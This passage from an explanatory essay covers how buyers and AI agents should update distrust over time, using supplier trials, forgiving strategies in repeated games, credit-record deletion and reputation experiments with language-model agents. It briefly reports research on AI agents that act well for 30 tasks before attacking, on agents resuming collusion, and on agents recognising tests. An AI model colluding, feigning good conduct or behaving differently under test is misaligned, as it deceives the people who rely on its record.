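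$$q(t + \Delta) = q^{\infty} + \big(q(t) - q^{\infty}\big)\,e^{-(\lambda + \mu)\Delta}, \qquad q^{\infty} = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \mu}$$

Here the recorded fact is "this supplier is bad", so λ is 0.02, μ is 0.01 and the long-run value $q^{\infty}$ is two thirds. If the buyer has just confirmed that the supplier is bad, *q*, the probability that the supplier is good, starts at zero. After 30 days it is 0.667 × (1 − e^−0.9), or about 0.40, although the supplier's record hasn't changed.

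Suppose a supplier, when good, would save the buyer $5 a day compared with the current supplier. Good spells last 100 days on average, so finding the supplier during one is worth about $500. Suppose also that a trial costs $40 and shows for certain whether the supplier is good. Five days after a failed trial, the chance of success is about 9%, so another trial is already worth more than it costs. But a buyer that tried every five days would waste a lot of money on failed trials. The next table shows the interval between trials that earns the most in the long run, if the buyer notices any relapse at once.

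| Cost of a trial | Best interval | Chance that the supplier is good by then | Average gain per day over never trying again |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 14 days | 23% | $2.83 |
| $40 | 30 days | 40% | $2.27 |
| $100 | 50 days | 52% | $1.56 |

Cutting the cost of a trial by three quarters roughly halves the best interval. A trial that costs more than about $333 is never worthwhile, because even after a very long wait the buyer needs 1.5 trials on average to find the supplier in a good spell.

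One small order is rarely enough to tell whether a supplier is good. If good suppliers deliver properly 95% of the time and bad ones 30%, a successful trial after 30 days raises the chance that the supplier is good from 40% to 68%. Two successes raise it to 87% and three to 95%. A supplier that cheats only on large orders, like the flour mill, would pass every small trial, so the buyer should increase order sizes gradually.

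The buyer also has to estimate the two rates, and it can learn how often bad suppliers reform only by trying some of them again. If it never does, it may conclude that bad suppliers never change.

ERRAND itself decides when an AI agent should spend an action on checking a fact instead of continuing with its task. If the agent is relying on the fact, a check could prevent a loss *ℓ* from using false information. If the agent has stopped using it, a check could recover a benefit *g*. The value of a check is

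$$\min\{\,q\,\ell,\ (1 - q)\,g\,\}$$

multiplied by how often the answer matters and how long it will stay relevant. The value is zero when the agent is certain either way and highest when the choice between using the fact and ignoring it is close. ERRAND pays for a check only if its value per action exceeds a price that rises when the budget for checks is tight.

Wu and colleagues tested ERRAND, which compares the value of possible checks, on a small language model, Qwen3-8B, in a simulated world where paths closed and prices changed without notice. With at most 12 checking actions per 100 steps, the agent succeeded on 71.9% of the relevant steps. Its success rate was 61.9% when it spent the same budget on checks without comparing their value, 61.4% when it checked at fixed intervals and 51.1% when it never checked. In a second simulated world, a schedule based on assumed half-lives scored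 68.3% at first but fell to 46.7% when facts changed at rates that no longer matched the assumptions. ERRAND stayed between 66.5% and 69.7%.

Wu and colleagues ran two further tests that are relevant to distrusted suppliers. Success fell by 5.0 percentage points when they made ERRAND treat every change as permanent, and by 3.1 points when they made it ignore free evidence about facts it had stopped using. A buyer can get similar evidence about a dropped supplier from other buyers' dated reports.

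These results come from an environment that changes much as assumed in the equation. Also, an upcoming check doesn't affect whether a closed path reopens, whereas a supplier that expects a trial may behave well only until the trial is over.

### Forgiveness when accidents happen

Two partners who keep dealing with each other can get stuck in distrust too. If each answers every defection by defecting, neither learns whether the other would cooperate again. With the payoffs used earlier, two tit-for-tat players who take turns retaliating after an accident each average 2.5 per round instead of 3.

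A second accident can restore cooperation or turn the alternation into constant mutual defection, where each player's payoff is 1. In the long run, the pair spends equal time in all four combinations of moves and gets an average payoff of 2.25, however rare accidents are, because rarer accidents make both cooperation and retaliation last longer.

A player using generous tit for tat forgives some of the other player's defections at random, cooperating instead of retaliating. If both players forgive a third of defections, an accidental defection leads to two retaliations on average before cooperation resumes. With these payoffs, a third is the most they can safely forgive. A player who defects once gains 2 immediately and loses 3 in the next round if the other retaliates, so defecting would be profitable if the chance of retaliation were below two thirds.

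Under contrite tit for tat, a player who defects by accident accepts one retaliation and keeps cooperating, so both players are cooperating again two rounds after the accident. This requires them to agree about what happened. If a buyer mistakes a good delivery for a bad one and withholds payment, the supplier has nothing to be contrite about and treats the missing payment as an unprovoked defection. Contrition can't end the dispute that follows, though forgiving an occasional defection can.

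Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied how people respond to accidental moves in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. They recruited 384 participants at Harvard to play for money. Each game had a 7/8 chance of continuing after every round, and in the main treatments a computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Players knew when the computer had reversed their own move, but not when it had reversed their partner's.

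The possibility of accidents made people more tolerant. In games where cooperating gave the partner four times what it cost, 66% of players kept cooperating after their partner's first defection, compared with 42% when there were no accidents. After cooperation broke down, players returned to it in 32% of the rounds where they could, compared with 19% without accidents.

Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which strategies people used and simulated how well each would do against that mix. The table gives the expected points per game at the lowest and highest benefits from cooperation. Tit for two tats defects only after two defections in a row, and "grim" never cooperates again after a single defection.

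| Strategy | Benefit 1.5 times the cost | Benefit 4 times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for two tats | 1.53 | 29.67 |
| Tit for tat | 2.40 | 29.01 |
| Grim | 3.02 | 23.99 |
| Always defect | 3.73 | 21.04 |

Tolerance was therefore profitable only when cooperation was valuable enough. It was also slightly exploitable. At the higher benefit, a player who defected in the first round and then played tit for two tats would have earned 0.2% more than one using the best cooperative strategy, though hardly anyone seems to have tried this.

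At the higher benefit, about 23% of participants still always defected, although this earned them the least. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that they had little chance to learn that cooperating could earn more, because many of them almost never tried it. Meeting a partner who opened with cooperation did not make the most persistent defectors more likely to cooperate in their next game. This resembles the hot stove effect, except that the players may have started with a false belief rather than a bad experience.

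Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2016, according to FORRT's entry for *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in a database of replications.

### Deleting bad records after a fixed time

Credit bureaus often have to delete bad records after a set period, whether or not the borrower has become more reliable. Deletion gives people a chance to borrow again when lenders would otherwise refuse them. It also removes information that may still be useful, and it can weaken the deterrent that a lasting record provides.

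US law requires credit bureaus to remove personal bankruptcies from credit reports after ten years. Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market*, found that removal substantially raised people's credit scores and the number and total limit of their bank cards. The rise was largest for the more creditworthy among them. Later, however, their scores were lower and they fell behind on payments more often than the scores based on their full records had predicted.

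The bankruptcies were still informative after ten years, which counts against deleting them. The borrowers also did worse than expected from their full records, so hidden information may not fully explain their results. Perhaps the extra credit led some of them to borrow more than they could repay.

Other borrowers may also pay for deletion. *The Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information* examines a 2012 policy in Chile that required credit bureaus to delete information about defaults. It notes that defaulters may gain at the expense of the non-defaulters with whom lenders now group them. For example, suppose 90 of every 100 borrowers have never defaulted and have a 2% risk of not repaying, while the other ten have defaulted and have a 20% risk. If a default costs the lender the whole loan, it needs to charge about 2% interest to the first group and 25% to the second to break even. If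 it can't tell the groups apart, it needs to charge everyone about 4%. Past defaulters then pay 21 percentage points less, and everyone else pays almost two points more.

A bad credit record can also affect people's work and earnings. Bos and Liberman studied a policy change in Sweden that altered how long past defaults stayed public. People whose defaults disappeared earlier were more likely to have a job, less likely to be self-employed and earned more. Distrust can therefore be partly self-fulfilling, because someone who can't get a job after a default is less able to repay the next loan. But Bos and Liberman note that the risk of losing work may encourage people to repay, which helps sustain lending without collateral.

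These findings don't support one expiry date for every kind of record. An old default might still predict repayment well but be a poor predictor of job performance, in which case it should be hidden from employers earlier than from lenders. Deleting a record doesn't by itself produce new evidence about the person, but a lender could get some at limited risk by offering a former bankrupt a card with a low limit.

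### Recovery through good conduct in MiniRep

*MiniRep*, the method for weighing AI agents' contributions to a debate, makes a distrusted agent's recovery depend on what it does after it comes under suspicion. The agent keeps submitting answers and the system keeps evaluating them, but they have little influence on the group's decision. A buyer could do something similar by asking a dropped supplier for samples to inspect but not use.

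When MiniRep flags an agent's answer as suspicious, it restricts the agent for at least the next three tasks, multiplying its weight by 0.02 and considering other agents first when choosing whose answers to count. It also raises several running measures of suspicion. These fall gradually as the agent submits valid answers, and faster once three valid answers in a row are unflagged and no more than 0.05 below the group's median quality. A valid answer that fails either condition resets the count.

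An agent can't escape suspicion by staying silent. If it submits nothing usable, the three-task restriction still counts down, but the measures of suspicion don't change. An agent flagged twice in a row needs four good answers before the system stops treating it as suspicious. It would need six without the extra reduction for a run of good answers.

Quick recovery matters because the detector makes many mistakes. On mathematics problems, it flagged about 35% of the answers that attackers had corrupted and about 9% of the rest. If those false flags were spread evenly, an honest agent would be restricted about a quarter of the time. If a single flag excluded an agent permanently, fewer than one in 100 honest agents would remain after 50 tasks.

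The researchers tested the whole system with ten agents, up to three of them malicious, on three sets of 100 tasks. They compared it with seven other ways of combining the answers, including the Beta model. The table shows average scores under attack, in percent, across 112 combinations of agents and attacks for each kind of task.

| Task | MiniRep | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 61.95 | 54.37 |
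| Programming | 78.15 | 77.92 |
| Labeling emotions, all labels correct | 21.16 | 19.59 |
| Labeling emotions, partial credit | 33.94 | 34.87 |

MiniRep did best in 84 of the 112 mathematics conditions. On programming tasks, the researchers also ran eight tests in which malicious agents behaved well for 30 tasks and then began to attack. MiniRep beat every alternative in five of these tests and tied for best in two.

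The researchers did not test MiniRep without its recovery rule, so it is unclear how much the rule contributed to these results. MiniRep also examines each current answer before deciding, which the alternatives did not do. The attackers never reformed, so the tests don't show how quickly a formerly malicious agent would regain its influence. The agents answered separately without debating, and the system had information about which of them ran on the same model.

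## AI agents that keep records of one another

MiniRep and Cairn store numbers about each agent, but agents that run on language models often keep written notes about their partners. In a game in *When Agents Lie* (2026), agents who share a bill announce whether they will order something cheap or expensive, and then order. After each round, every agent writes one or two sentences about each of the others and gives each a trust score from 1 to 5. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe RepuNet in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*. Each RepuNet record combines a written description with a score from −1 to 1. After each encounter, a language model writes a new record based on the old one and the latest events, and only the newest version counts.

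A note can hold details that a score can't, for example, that a supplier delivers standard parts on time but custom ones late. In the discounted Beta model, anyone can calculate how much last month's delivery still counts, but there is usually no fixed rule for how much a late delivery should change a language model's note that a supplier is "reliable so far". The note also doesn't show whether "reliable" is based on five dealings or 200.

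An agent can also interpret the same note differently from one reading to the next. Dignum and Dignum point out that older agent communication languages, such as KQML and FIPA-ACL, precisely defined acts like requests and promises, whereas a language model infers meaning statistically. A buyer that upgrades its model may therefore make different decisions from the same notes, even though no supplier has changed.

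Notes also age differently from scores, because an agent with many notes usually searches for those most relevant to its current task. A two-year-old note can come up first if its wording matches that task. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) criticizes memory systems that let contradictory entries accumulate with no principled way to resolve them. Some systems do take time into account. According to *TRACE* (2026), MemoryBank forgets entries based on their age and importance, and Zep tracks when facts are valid.

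### How an outdated note leads to a bad decision

Suppose the purchasing agent runs on a language model and keeps notes about a supplier's sales agent. It writes a note in March that is accurate at the time. In June, the supplier switches the sales agent to a new model that doesn't warn customers about delays.

| Stage | What happens | What could catch the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Writing (March) | The purchasing agent writes, "Always warns about delays. No need to confirm dates." | Adding the date, the sales agent's version and the number of delays it warned about |
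| Update (June) | The supplier announces the new model, and the purchasing agent saves the announcement as a separate note | Finding older notes about the sales agent and marking them as unconfirmed |
| Retrieval (September) | The purchasing agent searches for notes about delivery dates and finds the one from March but not the one from June | Retrieving all recent notes about the supplier, whatever their subject |
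| Decision (September) | It places an urgent order without confirming the date | Comparing the version in the note with the current version |
| Outcome (October) | The parts arrive late without warning, and the purchasing agent adds a note about it | Correcting the March note as well |

The best time to catch the problem is probably June, when the purchasing agent learns of the change and no order depends on the note yet. By September, it has to find both notes and connect them while working on something else.

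### STALE and the gap between noticing and acting

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested whether language models can tell that something they remember is no longer true. They wrote 400 scenarios in which a user says one thing and later says another that undermines it without contradicting it. In one example, a user who bikes to work every day mentions months later that they have broken a leg. The two statements are buried in up to 150,000 tokens of conversation, most of it unrelated. Each scenario comes with three queries, for a total of 1,200:

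- A direct question asks whether the old fact still holds, for instance whether the user still bikes to work.
- A question with a false premise takes the old fact for granted, for instance by asking for a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day.
- A practical task depends on the new situation without mentioning it, such as planning this week's commute.

The table shows the percentage of correct responses for some of the systems. LightMem and CUPMem are memory systems that both used GPT-4o mini as their language model.

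| System | Direct question | False premise | Practical task | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81 | 22 | 63 | 55 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59 | 4 | 31 | 31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22 | 2 | 23 | 16 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| LightMem | 37 | 1 | 16 | 18 |
| CUPMem | 90 | 77 | 38 | 68 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest among the existing systems, and eight of the 14 scored below 10%. Gemini usually recognized an outdated fact when asked about it directly. It was less likely to act on the change in a practical task, and it usually went along with a question that assumed the old fact. A purchasing agent might likewise answer correctly that a supplier has a new model and still place an order as if nothing had changed.

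Half of the scenarios require the model to infer a knock-on effect, as with the broken leg and the bike. Gemini scored 46% on these, compared with 64% when both statements were about the same fact, such as where the user lives. The purchasing agent's March note also goes out of date through a knock-on effect, because the announcement of a new model doesn't mention delays.

Memory systems often give wrong answers even when they retrieve the newer information. LightMem retrieved it for 77.5% of the direct questions but answered 56% of those incorrectly. Chao and colleagues traced part of the problem to the moment when new information arrives. LightMem found the related old entry in 60.5% of cases but classified only 3.3% of these entries as needing an update.

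Chao and colleagues built CUPMem, a prototype that checks older memories whenever new information arrives and marks any that no longer hold. These checks greatly improved its answers to questions with a false premise, but it still did worse than Gemini on practical tasks. The newest models in the comparison date from early 2026, so current ones may score much higher.

STALE covers users' circumstances, such as their health, homes and habits. Changes in another agent can be harder to notice. A broken leg clearly rules out cycling for a while, but one late delivery could be bad luck rather than a sign that the supplier has changed, and the supplier may never mention that it has changed its model.

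### Tests of outdated beliefs about other agents

In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent's knowledge of its peers goes out of date. Six agents answered questions together. Two had passages with useful evidence, and four had irrelevant passages. Before each of three revisions, an agent could read one other agent's latest answer. Over 40 questions, the agents built numerical records of which peers were useful to consult. They then answered 40 more questions with or without those records.

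In one version, the researchers moved the evidence to two agents that had previously had irrelevant passages. The old records then lowered the accuracy score by 1.5 points out of 100, compared with 0.1 points when the evidence stayed where it was. This difference, which the researchers had chosen in advance as their main result, could easily be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from 3.5 points worse to 0.7 points better). In tests of two larger models where the evidence stayed where it was, agents with accurate records consulted the useful peers more often, but their answers did not measurably improve.

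Records may do the most harm partway through a change. Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, had a central model choose among three other models' answers, using a numerical memory that discounts older results. They then changed which of the three was reliable. When 90% of the evidence reflected the new situation, the memory raised accuracy for all five central models, by 3 to 25 percentage points. When half of the evidence still favored the formerly reliable model, the memory lowered accuracy for four of the five, by 2 to 4 points.

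Some models barely use their peers' track records. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) describes a test in which a previously reliable peer gave a wrong answer and an unreliable one gave the right answer. Models trained only on whether their final answers were correct relied mainly on the peers' current answers and learned little from their histories. Such models can't be harmed much by outdated records or helped much by accurate ones.

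The tests by Chu and colleagues and Feng and colleagues used numerical memories. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) studied agents that carried a written summary from one game to the next. Teams of four had to assemble a password from the answers to four puzzles. An agent could pay a coin to check a teammate's puzzle. An agent that submitted a wrong password died, and if nobody submitted a password, a random agent died. Three agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth followed a script that determined when it gave wrong answers.

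When the scripted agent was always right, the four more capable models learned to check their teammates about 60% to 85% less than the same models did without memory. Two smaller models reduced their checking much less. When the scripted agent was right for three games and then wrong for two, Claude Opus 4.6 checked 2.5 times per game, compared with 1.3 times when the agent was always right.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's checks varied with the timing of the scripted agent's failures. It aimed 57% of its checks at that agent after wrong answers in the first two games, but only 24% when the wrong answers came in the first and fifth. A Beta model with r = 0.9 would slightly favor the opposite reaction because the second pattern includes a more recent failure. Its estimate after 11 games would be 0.80 for the first pattern and 0.79 for the second. Chen suggests that agents condense the past into a story,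 and that two failures in a row more easily become a story about an unreliable teammate. Each pattern had only ten runs, however.

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the opponent switched strategies once. The best language model adapted faster than ten human players, but the humans cooperated more in the long run after the switch.

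### Reputation and gossip among language models

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) is an early study of reputation among language models. Its agents played a donor game over several generations, with the most successful agents in each generation surviving into the next. Groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than those running on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which earned more than those running on GPT-4o. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object that the agents had centralized access to information about each other's behavior. They also note that the game had a fixed end, so purely self-interested players would have had no reason to cooperate.

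Ren and colleagues tested RepuNet with 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. Some agents initially favored the interests of the group and others their own. All could gossip, choose partners and cut ties with agents they distrusted. By the end of the prisoner's dilemma scenario, they cooperated 93% of the time, compared with 9% for agents without RepuNet. Removing gossip lowered cooperation only to 90%, while removing the reputation records lowered it to 46%. In another scenario, about 90% of the gossip was positive. If agents rarely pass on bad news, word that a trusted agent now behaves worse could spread slowly.

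Zhu and colleagues tested a game in which agents had only gossip to rely on. No two agents met more than once, and each recipient posted a public message about how the donor had behaved. Six of the eight language models never cooperated without these messages, but cooperation ranged from 60% to 100% with them. When the researchers replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had been told what the digits meant, and even then several models cooperated less than with messages. This is some of the best evidence that written records can do things simple scores can't.

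Reputation worked less well in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models on four games in which each player is tempted to act selfishly. On a scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone is selfish and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the models averaged 7% with no help and 32% when they could see their partners' recent actions, but only 23% when they could also see how their partners' earlier partners had behaved. Showing fewer past rounds tended to help, perhaps because the models handle long histories poorly.

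Differences in design may explain much of the gap between these results. Tewolde and colleagues told each agent to maximize its own points and matched agents at random, so unlike in RepuNet, agents couldn't avoid a partner with a bad reputation. The agents in the gossip experiment were also self-interested, but they had more reason to care about the future. A point in the next round was worth 0.99 points now, whereas each round of *CoopEval* had only an 80% chance of being followed by another.

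In their main experiments, none of these researchers gave an agent a new model while keeping its name and record. Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always defected, and the others cooperated with it less as they learned about its behavior. But an agent that has always defected is easier to recognize than one that earned a good reputation and then changed. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports a closer test. When a new agent replaced one of two colluding agents and the other kept its history, collusion returned more often than when both agents were new.

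### Three risks to cooperation

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of AI systems can fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Outdated records could contribute to all three.

One risk is that agents keep trusting another agent after an update has changed its behavior. For example, a buyer may keep skipping inspections because of a record that an older model earned. Zhang and Esposito observed that an update changed how a deployed interviewing agent behaved, but they did not study whether other agents kept trusting it. Chu and colleagues tested outdated trust more directly in an experiment, but their main result was inconclusive.

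A second risk is that an agent retaliates against a successor for what its predecessor did. Suppose a supplier replaces a dishonest sales agent with an honest one. The buyer still has a note that this supplier takes the money and ships bad parts, so it withholds payment. The new sales agent then writes a note that this buyer doesn't pay, and starts shipping bad parts. The buyer's note is accurate again, and with the payoffs used earlier, each side earns 1 per round instead of 3.

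Nobody seems to have tested this whole sequence, so the risk is still theoretical, although experiments support parts of the argument. Ren and colleagues cite studies in which language-model agents often responded to a single defection by never cooperating again. But the opponent in those studies had itself defected, and an agent that knew it was dealing with a new version might be more forgiving.

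The third risk is that many records go out of date at once because the agents share a model. Suppose a buyer deals with 20 suppliers, and each supplier's model has a 5% chance of changing significantly in a given month. The table compares three cases.

| | Average number of outdated records | Chance that at least ten go out of date together |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 suppliers use different models | 1 | About 1 in 90 million |
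| 12 share a model, and the other eight use different ones | 1 | 5% |
| All 20 share a model | 1 | 5% |

In every case, an average of one record goes out of date each month, so the average doesn't show the difference between the cases. A backup supplier also provides less protection if it uses the same model as the main supplier. The probability that both records go out of date in the same month is 5% if the two suppliers share a model and 0.25% if they use different models.

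A buyer that knows its suppliers share a model can also detect a change sooner by testing all their deliveries together. The cumulative-sum test described earlier takes about nine dealings to detect a fall in the success rate from 95% to 60%. With one delivery a week from each of the 20 suppliers, separate tests would take about nine weeks on average, while a single test on all the deliveries would take about three days. But registries such as ERC-8004 don't require agents to disclose their models.

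So far, the case that records go out of date simultaneously rests mostly on argument. The calculation assumes that a change affects every supplier equally, but suppliers' own instructions and safeguards could soften it for some. Feng and colleagues tested a memory that also recorded which agents tend to fail together. This raised accuracy by a further 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points when 90% of the evidence reflected the new situation. The three models being judged were all different, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly copies of one model fail together.

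### The case for relying less on records

If records of AI agents go out of date so easily, buyers could rely more on safeguards that don't depend on an agent's past behavior. Tewolde and colleagues compared several such safeguards with reputation, using the same models and games.

| Arrangement | Average payoff (0% = all selfish, 100% = all cooperate) |
|---|---|
| No help | 7% |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 23% |
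| Reputation, showing partners' own actions | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that can act for the players | 70% |
| A contract with payments between players | 80% |

The prisoner's dilemma used earlier shows why a contract can replace a record. Suppose a contract requires any player who defects to pay the other 3 points. If the other player cooperates, defecting now earns 5 − 3 = 2, while cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1, because the two payments cancel out, while cooperating earns 0 + 3 = 3. Cooperating is better either way, so the buyer doesn't need to know the supplier's past, and the contract works just as well right after the supplier installs a new model.

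Contracts require somebody to verify that a player defected and collect the penalty. In these games everyone could see what each player had done, but a client may not learn for months that a software audit missed a serious bug. A supplier that can disappear and return under a new name may never pay unless it has left a deposit. Tewolde and colleagues also found that contracts worked less well for weaker models, with GPT-4o averaging only 45%. A mediator avoids the need for payments, but the players have to trust it.

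Inspecting everything can also take too much time. In the survival game, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 5.6 checks per game when its teammate sometimes failed, and its agents survived 44% of the time. GPT-5.1 made 1.9 checks per game, and its agents survived 84% of the time. Nearly all the Gemini agents' deaths happened because nobody submitted a password. The game penalizes delay heavily, but many real tasks also have deadlines. Fresh tests can also mislead if the agent recognizes them.

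Records can help a buyer decide when to use these safeguards. Suppose an inspection costs $2 and always catches a bad delivery, which would otherwise cost the buyer $50. Inspecting is worthwhile if more than 4% of deliveries are bad. After 200 good deliveries, the Beta model puts the risk at about 0.5%, so the buyer should stop inspecting. If the supplier then announces a new model and the buyer gives the old record a carry-over weight of 0.05, the estimated risk rises to 8.3%, and the buyer should start inspecting again. After 14 good deliveries from the new model, the estimated risk falls below 4% and the buyer can stop.
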